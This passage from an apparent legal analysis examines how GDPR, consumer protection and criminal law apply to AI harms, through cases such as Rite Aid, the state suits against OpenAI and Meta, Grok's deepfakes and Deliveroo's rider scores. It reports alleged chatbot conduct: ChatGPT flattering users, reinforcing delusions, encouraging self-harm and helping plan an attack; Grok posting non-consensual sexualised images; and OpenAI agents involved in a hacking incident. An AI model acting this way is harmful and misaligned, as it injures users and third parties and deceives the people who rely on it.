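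An injured person has a better claim if the data error caused the injury. If hospital software attached another patient's allergy record to a man's file and a doctor gave him the wrong drug as a result, he could sue the hospital under Article 82 of the GDPR, which does not exclude bodily harm. He would have to prove the inaccuracy and its effect on his treatment, and the hospital would then have to prove it was not responsible for the error.

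## Consumer protection law

Consumer protection law covers false answers like the one Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt. An airline that tells customers something false about refunds misleads them, whether the words come from an employee, a web page or a chatbot.

The basic federal rule in the United States is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it. Every state has a similar statute, which its attorney general enforces, and most of these statutes also let consumers sue. None of them mentions AI, but EPIC, a privacy group, points out that none exempts it.

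### The two tests

A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the firm meant to mislead or that anyone lost money. A firm also needs evidence for a factual claim before making it, so the FTC can win by showing that nobody tested the claim.

A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions, which Congress wrote into the act in 1994:

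1. It causes substantial injury to consumers, or is likely to. A small loss for each of many people is enough.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

Neither test requires anyone to explain how a model works. In a deception case, the regulator compares a company's claim with its product's results. In 2025, for example, the FTC alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing found it 53% accurate on ordinary writing.

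In an unfairness case, the regulator looks at what happened to people. If 5,000 applicants each lost $1,900 because of duplicate arrest records, as in Rosa's invented example, the injury is substantial. The applicants could not have avoided it, since few renters know which company screened them, and counting one arrest three times benefits nobody. The FTC would need the files and the rejections, which it can demand, but it would not need the formula behind the score.

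Unfairness also avoids the need to prove which victims a fault harmed, a requirement that defeats many tort claims. In the earlier example of a chatbot fault that raised suicides from 10 to 15, none of the fifteen families could win in tort. A regulator does not have to identify which five deaths the fault caused, because a practice likely to cause five more deaths meets the first condition. The company would then argue about benefits and might say that its chatbot talks other users out of suicide. The regulator should reply that the relevant comparison is between the product with and without the fault, not between chatbots and no chatbots.

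### Refunds, penalties and orders

The FTC lost its main way of getting refunds in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). Scott Tucker's payday loan companies had misled borrowers about what they would owe, and a lower court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. As it had for decades, the FTC relied on a provision that lets courts grant it a "permanent injunction". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this provision does not let courts order refunds, because an injunction stops future conduct.

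The FTC can still get refunds if a firm breaks a more specific rule or statute, such as the one on collecting children's data, or if the firm agrees to pay. If the firm has broken only section 5, the FTC must first win an order in its own administrative process, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A merely careless developer would rarely meet that test, so people injured by a system that is unsafe rather than fraudulent can expect little money from a contested federal case.

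The FTC also cannot get civil penalties for a first violation of section 5. It can seek more than $50,000 per violation if the firm has broken an earlier order or certain rules. State attorneys general can usually seek penalties for a first violation, which is one reason they now bring the largest cases.

Conduct orders are the FTC's most dependable remedy. They typically last 20 years and can require testing, warnings, outside assessments and reports to the agency. Some also require the firm to delete models it built from data it should not have had. In 2021 the photo storage company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models it had trained on its users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy any algorithms it had built from data its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

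Ordering a firm to delete its model makes sense because erasing only the photos would let it keep what it built from them. Such an order would be much harder to justify for a large language model. The Canadian investigation of ChatGPT showed that these models cannot simply unlearn part of their training data, so a deletion order over a small part of the data could force the developer to delete the whole model. Everalbum and WW agreed to their orders, and neither had a product on that scale.

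### Rite Aid

The clearest use of the unfairness test against an AI system is the FTC's case against Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain. From 2012 to 2020, hundreds of its stores used face recognition to spot people whom staff had suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed innocent customers, accused them in front of others, told them to leave or called the police. In one store an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

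The agency did not need to know why the software failed. It alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before or after installing it, had loaded it with blurred images from security cameras and phones, and had barely trained its staff. One person's entry in the database set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores across the country. No one could have visited that many stores in that time, so anyone checking the log would have noticed the errors. False matches were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. Shoppers could not have avoided the harm, because Rite Aid did not tell them what the cameras were for and had told employees not to reveal it.

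Rite Aid disputed the allegations and settled without admitting them. It accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for security, and agreed to delete the images and any models built from them and to tell its suppliers to delete their copies. The company was in bankruptcy and paid nothing, so the girl and the other shoppers got no money from the case. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the order is now useful mainly as a warning to other retailers.

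### Exaggerated claims, and the FTC since 2025

Most of the FTC's other AI cases are about advertising. In September 2024 it announced five at once. DoNotPay, which sold "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's, according to the FTC, and agreed to pay $193,000. Three of the others concerned schemes that promised buyers income from online shops run with AI. (The fifth, against the writing tool Rytr, ended in an order that the agency itself withdrew in December 2025.)

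False claims of this kind can be dangerous. Evolv sold schools AI-based security scanners that it said would detect weapons. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that the scanners had missed some weapons, including a seven-inch knife that a student then used in a stabbing at school. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts and barred Evolv from making unsupported claims, but it did not require Evolv to improve the scanners.

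Since the FTC came under Republican leadership in January 2025, it has kept bringing cases about false claims, including the one against Workado. In September 2025 it also ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' effects on young users. The FTC uses such orders to conduct studies, and they are not accusations. Since May 2026 it has also enforced a new statute, the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI fakes.

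The White House has tried to use the FTC Act against state regulation. A December 2025 executive order told the FTC to explain when a state law that requires developers to alter truthful output would conflict with the federal ban on deception. The order could not repeal any state's consumer statute.

### Florida's complaint against OpenAI

Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of its ten counts rely on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The other six allege negligence, gross negligence, strict product liability (two counts), fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, so the state is also making most of the arguments that injured families make in tort.

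Florida tries to prove deception by contrasting OpenAI's statements with ChatGPT's behaviour. The company told parents that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a team of experts with doctorates in the user's pocket. Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman knew the chatbot often gave false or dangerous answers. Some of its evidence is weak. For example, it cites a study that found errors in 45% of chatbots' answers about the news, but the study covered several companies' products. Florida also argues that ChatGPT misleads people by using first-person pronouns and emotional language, as if it were human. Most reasonable adults know they are using software, but the argument is stronger for young children.

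In its unfairness count, Florida objects to the product itself, citing inadequate age checks, safety testing and warnings, along with features that encourage compulsive use. A further count treats alleged breaches of the federal children's privacy rules as unfair practices under state law. Florida expressly makes no federal claim, and *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to state court in September. The same month, the state asked for a temporary injunction to restrict ChatGPT's further development, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026).

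Florida is seeking up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, as well as damages and permanent orders. A violation counts as wilful even if the firm only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. It could count each misleading advertisement, each Floridian who saw it or each child who opened an account. The state says tens of thousands of children under 13 use ChatGPT there. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

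### Eight more states, and the case against Meta

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Each sued in its own courts, but Bernard and Hendrix found that the states share lawyers and that long passages of the complaints are identical. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The suits came out of a broader investigation. In June, New York served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, demanding records about advertising, minors and ChatGPT's tendency to tell users what they want to hear (Harvey, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*, 2026).

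The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They say the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse OpenAI of making it agreeable so that people would trust it and use it longer, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections, and says policy should apply to the whole industry rather than one company.

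The states had already brought a very similar case against Meta. In 2023 dozens of them accused it of making Facebook and Instagram addictive, misleading families about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. The deception claims held up best. In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss the case (*Meta Must Face Consumer Protection Claims By State Attorneys General*, from MediaPost). She held that Section 230 shielded Meta from unfairness claims over some design features, but not from claims over its own statements about safety. In June 2026 she found enough factual dispute over both deception and harmful design to send the states' claims to trial.

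Trial began on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled with 51 attorneys general eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day. The states put its value at $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion and Meta at about $18 billion, according to PPC Land. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that about $5 billion depends on whether Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt similar limits and agree to comparable payments. Four states had sought roughly $200 billion at the trial (Calvert, 2026), so even the maximum is less than a tenth of that.

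New Mexico, which sued Meta separately, won $942 million, less than half of it under consumer law, though some coverage of the suits against OpenAI credits the whole sum to the consumer protection approach. In March 2026, a Santa Fe jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer statute and set penalties of $375 million, or $5,000 each. A judge added $567 million for public nuisance in August, as Gioino (2026) explains in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. Florida's maximum penalty per violation is twice New Mexico's, so 75,000 violations there could cost OpenAI $750 million.

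For product safety, the design terms of the multistate settlement matter more than the money. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones for users under 18:

- a limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours;
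- no visible counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- the option of a feed that does not use their data to choose what they see;
- stronger checks to identify under-18s and remove under-13s.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and can raise concerns with the attorneys general. The judgment also forbids Meta from misleading people about its safety features. If Meta's rivals accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will grow to nine hours. The Daily Journal reports that the judge worried about teenagers getting around the controls and about those whose parents will not or cannot supervise them. Only the participating governments can enforce the agreement. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that the agreement does not pay injured families, who keep their own claims.

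A similar settlement with OpenAI could copy the age checks, the auditor and the ban on misleading statements. Time limits would do less good, because a chatbot can give fatal advice in a single reply. The states would have to regulate what the model does in a dangerous conversation, and such rules are much harder to write than a curfew. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, says his state's court victory includes one simple rule of this kind, a ban on romantic and sexualised conversations between Meta's chatbots and minors. He regrets that the national settlement has no equivalent.

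### The European Union: DeepSeek and the warning label

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. It prohibits misleading statements and omissions, aggressive selling, and any practice that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort the average consumer's decisions. When a practice foreseeably affects a vulnerable group, such as children, courts judge it by its likely effect on an average member of that group. An authority can require a firm to prove its factual claims.

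National authorities enforce the directive. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened a case under the directive against DeepSeek for not warning users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot could "hallucinate", meaning produce false information that looks true. Because the case concerned an omission, the authority did not have to prove that any particular answer had hurt anyone. It closed the case around the end of 2025, without a fine or a finding of wrongdoing, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give clearer warnings, including in Italian. The authority could fine DeepSeek up to €10 million for breaking those commitments.

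DeepSeek's commitments mainly concerned how it describes its chatbot's errors. A user who reads the warning may check a medical answer, but the answer is as likely to be wrong as before. Since 2022 the directive has also required member states to give misled consumers individual remedies, such as compensation or cancellation of the contract. Those remedies would suit a European in Moffatt's position, but they would not help one in Rosa's position if the screening company's only false claim about "verified" records was in an advertisement to landlords, because the directive does not protect business customers.

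### Canada

Canada's Competition Act prohibits false or misleading claims to the public on any point that matters to buyers. A firm must also test performance claims properly before making them, and must be able to prove that it did. If an AI company advertised a chatbot as safe for teenagers without adequate tests, the Competition Bureau, which enforces the act, could take it to the Competition Tribunal. The maximum penalty for a first case is the higher of C$10 million or three times the benefit the company gained. If the benefit can't be calculated, 3% of worldwide revenue replaces the benefit-based figure. The tribunal can also order refunds, and since June 2025 private parties have been able to bring cases with its permission.

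The act's marketing rules contain no general unfairness test, so they would be hard to enforce against a company that released a dangerous system but promised nothing. Provincial statutes go further. Quebec's Consumer Protection Act bars merchants from omitting important facts and lets consumers claim damages, cancellation and punitive damages. In *Richard v. Time* (2012), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a mailing that led a man to believe he had won more than US$800,000. It held that Quebec judges must ask what impression an advertisement would give a "credulous and inexperienced" consumer, and awarded him C$16,000, nearly all of it punitive. A small-print disclaimer would not protect a chatbot company under the court's test.

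No Canadian authority appears to have obtained a penalty or an order under either act over an AI system. The closest case is Moffatt's, which he won in negligence.

### Does this law reach unsafe systems, or only false claims about them?

Critics can fairly object that consumer protection law punishes firms more for what they say about safety than for how unsafe their products are. DeepSeek improved its warnings, Evolv had to stop making unsupported claims, and Workado had to back its numbers with evidence. A developer could draw the wrong lesson and publish fewer safety commitments, since an attorney general can check every specific promise against the facts. A vague slogan about benefiting humanity is much harder to disprove than a promise to run a particular test before release.

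The unfairness test is the best reply, and Rite Aid shows that it works. The FTC's main charge there did not depend on any false statement, and more modest advertising would not have protected the shoppers. The Meta settlement changed the product as well as the publicity. But Meta agreed to those changes in a case that combined deception, design and children's data, so it is unclear how much the design claims would have achieved alone. In New Mexico, the judge relied on public nuisance for most of the money awarded to the state.

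Unfairness is also harder to prove against a chatbot than against a hidden camera. Adults choose to use ChatGPT, and OpenAI could argue that a clear warning lets them avoid the harm. That argument is weak for a 13-year-old and weaker still for someone in a delusion, who is least able to act on a warning. It fails for people like Suzanne Adams, who did not use ChatGPT. But OpenAI could reply that she was not its consumer, and courts have not settled whether her death would count as an injury to consumers.

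Consumer protection law is least useful before a product reaches anyone. MLex (2026) reports that state attorneys general are considering using their consumer statutes after OpenAI's agents were involved in a hacking incident in the summer of 2026. Some observers doubt that these statutes cover internal tests of models the company was not selling.

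## Criminal law

Criminal law, unlike consumer protection law, can apply to a company that has no customers, because a prosecutor acts for the public and anyone can be the victim, but it requires much more proof.

The prosecutor must prove the forbidden act and the required mental state, or mens rea, beyond reasonable doubt. People act intentionally if they want the result, knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing, and recklessly if they see a serious risk and take it anyway. Some statutes also punish criminal negligence, which requires no awareness of the risk but does require carelessness far worse than civil negligence.

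### How a company becomes guilty

A company has no mind of its own, so the prosecutor has to prove that someone who works there had the guilty state of mind. Under American federal law, a company is guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1909. It applies even if the employee is junior or the company had forbidden the conduct. For most serious crimes, many states instead require that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence.

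Canada rewrote its rules in 2004, after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia had killed 26 miners and the prosecutions had collapsed. For crimes of negligence, section 22.1 of the Criminal Code requires proof of two things:

1. An employee or other representative committed the offence, or several did so between them, in the sense that their combined conduct would be a crime if one person had done it all.
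2. The senior officer responsible for that part of the business departed markedly from the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence.

Prosecutors can also rely on section 217.1, which requires anyone who directs how another person works to take reasonable steps to prevent the work from injuring that person or anybody else. This duty would apply to a manager who directs the engineers of a driving system, but probably not to someone who gives instructions only to an AI agent, because an AI agent is not a person.

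These rules suit AI failures fairly well, since such failures often result from several people's mistakes. If one engineer turns off a safety check and another skips the test that would have revealed it, neither may be criminally negligent alone. A Canadian prosecutor can combine their conduct, whereas American courts have mostly refused to combine several innocent states of mind into a guilty one. Convictions of companies are still uncommon. The best-known followed the collapse of a suspended platform in Toronto in 2009, which killed four workers who had too few safety lines. The construction company was fined C$750,000 and a project manager went to prison. No Canadian prosecutor appears to have used either section in a case involving an AI system.

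In the EU, criminal law is mostly national. Germany does not prosecute companies and relies on administrative fines. France prosecutes companies for offences that their governing bodies or representatives commit on their behalf, with maximum fines five times those for individuals. EU directives require every member state to punish certain crimes, including those involving child sexual abuse images and, from June 2027, the sharing of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) without consent. The GDPR also lets member states add criminal penalties for misusing data, and Clearview AI has faced a criminal complaint in Austria based on such a penalty.

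### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On April 21, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University. The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) reports that the state's main evidence is ChatGPT's alleged answers to questions from Phoenix Ikner, the accused shooter, about which gun and ammunition would suit an attack, and when and where he could hurt the most people.

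Uthmeier relies on Florida's "principals" statute, under which anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. The Florida First District Court of Appeal's *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida* (2013) sets out the standard jury instruction. The defendant must have consciously intended that the crime be committed, and must have done or said something that was meant to help or encourage it and actually did. The defendant need not have been present. *Principal Theory*, a Tampa defence firm's guide, quotes a 2010 ruling that a judge should not give this instruction without evidence of conscious intent.

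ChatGPT's answers could count as verbal help with a crime. OpenAI disputes this, saying that the chatbot gave facts available across the internet and did not encourage anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). That reply is weaker than it sounds, because public information can still help someone commit a crime. A friend who looks up a bank's opening hours for a robber is helping him, even though the hours are posted on the door.

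Intent is the main obstacle. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* reports Uthmeier's claim that the chatbot would face a charge of first-degree murder if it were a person. Because it is software, the state needs a person at OpenAI who meant the shooting to happen, and nobody appears to have alleged that any employee even read the conversation beforehand.

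Laura Sheppard, a Californian defence lawyer, concludes in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (2026) that prosecutors cannot prove intent against developers who had no wish to help criminals, however foreseeable an occasional tragedy may be. She thinks developers would have the same defence as Joseph Lauria, who ran a telephone answering service in the 1960s. He knew that some of his customers were prostitutes but charged them no more than anyone else. A California appeal court held that he was not guilty because he had no stake in their business and no intent to further it. That ruling was narrower than Sheppard's conclusion, because it concerned a minor offence and the judges suggested that a supplier's knowledge might be enough by itself if the crime were serious.

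OpenAI may have helped Ikner without knowing it, so Florida would have a much better case if somebody at the company had read his messages, understood them and left the account open. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's reviewers did understand the danger before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. But it accuses them of keeping silent, and failing to report a threat does not normally count as aiding a crime.

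Prosecutors could charge recklessness or negligence, which do not require proof that the company wanted anyone to die. Matthew Tokson, a law professor quoted by The Star, says that a convincing case would probably need internal documents showing that the company recognised the risk and did not take it seriously enough. In Florida, a killing by "culpable negligence" is manslaughter, a felony. The state would still have to prove that the company caused the deaths, even though a gunman chose to kill.

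The corporate convictions that The Star lists for comparison, such as Volkswagen's over its emissions tests, involved human decisions. Volkswagen's is the most useful comparison because its crime was also carried out by software. Its engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Prosecutors could show who had the code written and why, whereas nobody at OpenAI wrote the answers that Ikner received.

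The state's subpoena is consistent with a search for a responsible person. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) lists the demands, including two years of policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, organisation charts for three dates, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. The state later widened the investigation to the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, because the suspect had also used the chatbot. In June the state described the investigation as ongoing. No charges had been reported by September 29, when Rohrer's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) covered the state's civil case.

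Three weeks before that, Uthmeier had asked for a new law. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) explains that, under the proposal, prosecutors could seek criminal penalties against any company that owns, controls or distributes an AI system that takes part in a crime, including firms with practical control over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. The penalties could include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* adds that legislators will not consider a bill before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session.

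The proposal suggests that Uthmeier doubts the existing law is enough, since he would have less need of a new offence if he expected the principal statute to work. His office did not specify what a company would have to know or intend, which is the hardest question, and WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that nobody had drafted the text. An offence that required intent would fail for the same reason as the current theory, while one that required neither knowledge nor intent would make a careful developer a criminal whenever a user got past its safeguards. Recklessness is the obvious middle course. Whatever the legislature chooses, the new offence could not apply to the 2025 shooting, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

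### Who has been convicted

So far the people convicted over AI harms have mostly been users. According to Florida's announcement, a man was sentenced to 135 years for possessing child sexual abuse images, some of them made with AI, though it is unclear how much of the sentence was for those images. In March 2026 the state made creating such images a second-degree felony. In Quebec in 2023, a judge sentenced Steven Larouche to more than three years in prison for making deepfake videos of child abuse, on top of a longer term for his collection of other material. Canada's definition of child sexual abuse material already covered computer-made images, so the court needed no new statute.

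When a company's system kills someone, the person closest to it is the easiest to prosecute. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. Prosecutors said the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on her phone. She was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

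The county attorney who reviewed the case had announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. In their full findings, published eight months later, federal crash investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention first, but also criticised Uber's weak safety culture and poor supervision of its drivers. The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

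Under section 22.1 of Canada's Criminal Code, the negligence of Vasquez, the safety driver, could have counted as the underlying offence because she was a representative of the company, provided it amounted to a crime under Canadian law. The case against Uber would have depended on whether its safety executives had departed markedly from reasonable care by relying on one bored person to watch an unfinished system. Uber might have been acquitted, but a court could have considered its executives' conduct.

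### Sexualised images made with Grok

Criminal law fits some AI harms much better than it fits a death that follows a conversation with a chatbot. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Many of the victims were women who had posted ordinary pictures, and some were children. Because the image is itself the harm as well as the evidence, nobody has to prove that it led to a later injury. The victim is identifiable, and a user who types the request plainly intends the result.

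The company's guilt is a harder question, but easier than in Florida because the complaints were so public. On January 2, 2026, two French legislators reported the images to the Paris prosecutor, who added them to an existing investigation of X, according to ma.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. A company that kept supplying the function after that could hardly say it did not know. French law also requires less than Florida's, since an accomplice must have knowingly helped with the crime but need not have wanted it to happen.

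French police and Europol searched X's Paris office on February 3. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) says the investigation also covers Holocaust denial by Grok and the promotion of far-right content. Musk did not attend an interview on April 20. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that in May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation. Formal investigation requires serious evidence but is neither a conviction nor a decision to hold a trial. If the suspects do not appear, a judge can issue a warrant that has the same effect. X denies wrongdoing.

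The possible fine is small. The French offence of making sexual deepfakes public carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to ma.hu. Companies usually face five times the fine for individuals, which here would be €300,000. Other offences under investigation carry more. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, put its legal risks over Grok at more than €460 million in a stock market filing. Most of that sum must come from other kinds of law.

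| Where | Who acted | Kind of law | Step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris prosecutor, then investigating judges | Criminal | Judicial investigation, May 2026 |
| EU | European Commission | Digital Services Act, which regulates platforms | Formal proceedings, January 2026 |
| Ireland | Data Protection Commission | Data protection | Inquiry, February 2026 |
| Canada | Federal privacy commissioner | Data protection | Existing investigation of X widened, January 2026 |
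| California | Attorney general | Several state laws | Investigation and demand to stop, January 2026 |
| Virginia and Oregon | Attorneys general | Civil suits in state courts | Filed November 2026 |

Virginia and Oregon allege that the developers deliberately kept Grok's safeguards weak to attract users to a lagging product. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice* (2026), a summary of Wired's reporting, says the complaints quote safety instructions that told the system to presume good faith and said that "teenage" and "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor. If the quotations are accurate, they are the kind of internal document that Tokson thought a criminal case would need. The states also say that xAI sent tens of thousands of incomplete reports to the national centre that collects reports of child abuse images, and that the centre could not act on 90% of them.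 It is a federal offence for a provider to knowingly fail to report such images, but the law largely leaves the report's contents to the provider, so a poor report may not be a crime.

Victims have also sued, including Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children. xAI has sued one of its users in Texas, a 67-year-old man it accuses of sexualising pictures of adults and children (24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026)). The suit supports the company's position that users are to blame.

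xAI made its main changes before most of these proceedings began. On January 9 it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, which left the function in place for anyone willing to pay. On January 14 it said it had blocked Grok on X from putting real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too. By then governments on several continents were threatening action, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. The French referral was one pressure among many, and the police search came three weeks after the second change. Nor did the changes solve the problem. In June, Clubic reports, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and guides to getting round the limits were circulating openly.

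### The Take It Down Act

The United States had little federal criminal law on sexual images of adults until the Take It Down Act of May 2025. The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, and it expressly covers AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a child. For a fake of an adult, the prosecutor must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern.

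The offence covers publishing an image, but not making one or building the tool that makes it. This limit doesn't prevent the prosecution of an ordinary user who posts a fake. But when Grok's own account posted the images in reply to a user's request, the company's system published them, and a prosecutor would still need to identify a person who knowingly did so.

The act also requires platforms to remove a reported image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek civil penalties. Victims usually want removal first, but the duty begins only after somebody has found the image and complained. It applies to services that mainly host users' content, which X plainly does, but it is less clear whether a chatbot's own website qualifies.

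Canada's 2015 offence of sharing intimate images without consent covers a "recording" of a person, and it is unclear whether that includes a fake. A federal bill introduced in December 2025 proposed to add deepfakes explicitly.

### What prosecution adds, and what it costs

Only criminal law can send an executive to prison, and no insurer or employer can take on that penalty for them. The threat of prison may matter more to a very rich company's managers than any fine. A conviction also carries a stigma, and Tokson expects even a modest sentence to seriously damage a developer's reputation.

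Prosecutors also have powers that claimants lack. Florida could demand OpenAI's internal policies without first explaining to a judge which step had gone wrong, and French police could search an office. These powers avoid much of the "Catch-22" that Cen and colleagues describe in civil cases. They are weaker across borders, since French judges would need American cooperation to question Musk in the United States or to obtain records held there.

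Prosecutors rarely use these powers against companies. American federal courts sentence roughly a hundred organisations a year, compared with more than 60,000 individuals. Brandon Garrett, a Duke University law professor also quoted by The Star, does not consider prosecutions a substitute for regulation, which he calls "a much more sensible system".

Victims get little from most prosecutions. An American court can order a convicted company to compensate them, but only after a conviction, and judges sometimes pause civil suits while a criminal case is pending. In France, a victim can join the criminal case and claim damages from the same court. A woman whose picture Grok altered could therefore seek damages in any criminal case that follows the Paris investigation, but the families in Florida could not do the same in a prosecution there.

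Criminal liability can also reduce safety. If the best evidence against a developer is a memo showing that its staff recognised a danger, its lawyers will advise engineers to write fewer memos, and perhaps to run fewer tests. Attorney-client privilege already keeps Workday's bias tests from its opponents, even though the company faces only a civil suit. An offence that depends on what executives knew gives them a reason not to look for problems. Under Canada's test of marked departure from reasonable care, by contrast, a company has a reason to keep thorough records of testing and repairs, since it can use them in its defence.

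## The same harm taken through different laws

A difference in size between awards under two laws may reflect different injuries rather than different laws. Three disputes allow a fairer comparison because in each, several courts and regulators applied different laws to the same system or a very similar one. The disputes concern the scores that delivery platforms gave Italian riders, the face database of the American company Clearview AI, and the Dutch tax authority's search for childcare benefit fraud.

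### Riders' scores in Italy

Until November 2, 2020, Deliveroo's riders in Italy could book their working hours through the company's app. Each Monday the app opened the next week's calendar in three waves. The 15% of riders with the best scores could book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m., and everyone else from 5 p.m. Antonio Prisco, a rider from Naples, testified that he could book as many as 40 hours in the first wave, 13 to 17 in the second and one or two in the third.

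The score had two parts. One fell when a rider missed a session he had booked, and the other rose when he worked on weekend evenings. To count as present, he had to log in from inside the delivery zone within 15 minutes of the start. A rider who stayed away because of a strike, an illness or a sick child therefore lost points, and with them the chance of work in later weeks.

Three local unions of the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued Deliveroo under anti-discrimination law in December 2019. On December 31, 2020, Judge Chiara Zompì of the Bologna labour court ruled for them, holding that Deliveroo's rider score indirectly discriminated against riders who went on strike (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021). Italian courts count union activity among the personal beliefs that the law protects, and without that precedent the strikers would have had no protected characteristic to rely on.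 The unions did not have to name an injured rider, because Italian law lets them sue in their own right when a discriminatory practice affects a group whose members are not readily identifiable.

Deliveroo argued that its software did not register why a rider had missed a session. Zompì held that this was the problem, since the score treated a striker like someone who simply hadn't turned up. The company's own witness said that staff did correct scores in two situations, after an accident that affected consecutive shifts and after the app crashed. Deliveroo could therefore have allowed for strikes and illness but chose not to. It never explained how it calculated the scores, and the judge held that it had the burden of doing so because only it had the information.

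The riders could share information with each other, which gave them evidence that rejected job applicants usually lack. For months Prisco recorded changes in his scores, waiting times and penalties, and kept screenshots and messages from colleagues. NIdiL CGIL's *Controvento* (2026), a manual for union officials, credits this record with helping to win the case. Bologna's appeal court ruled in the dispute in December 2023, and the manual lists both decisions among those officials can use.

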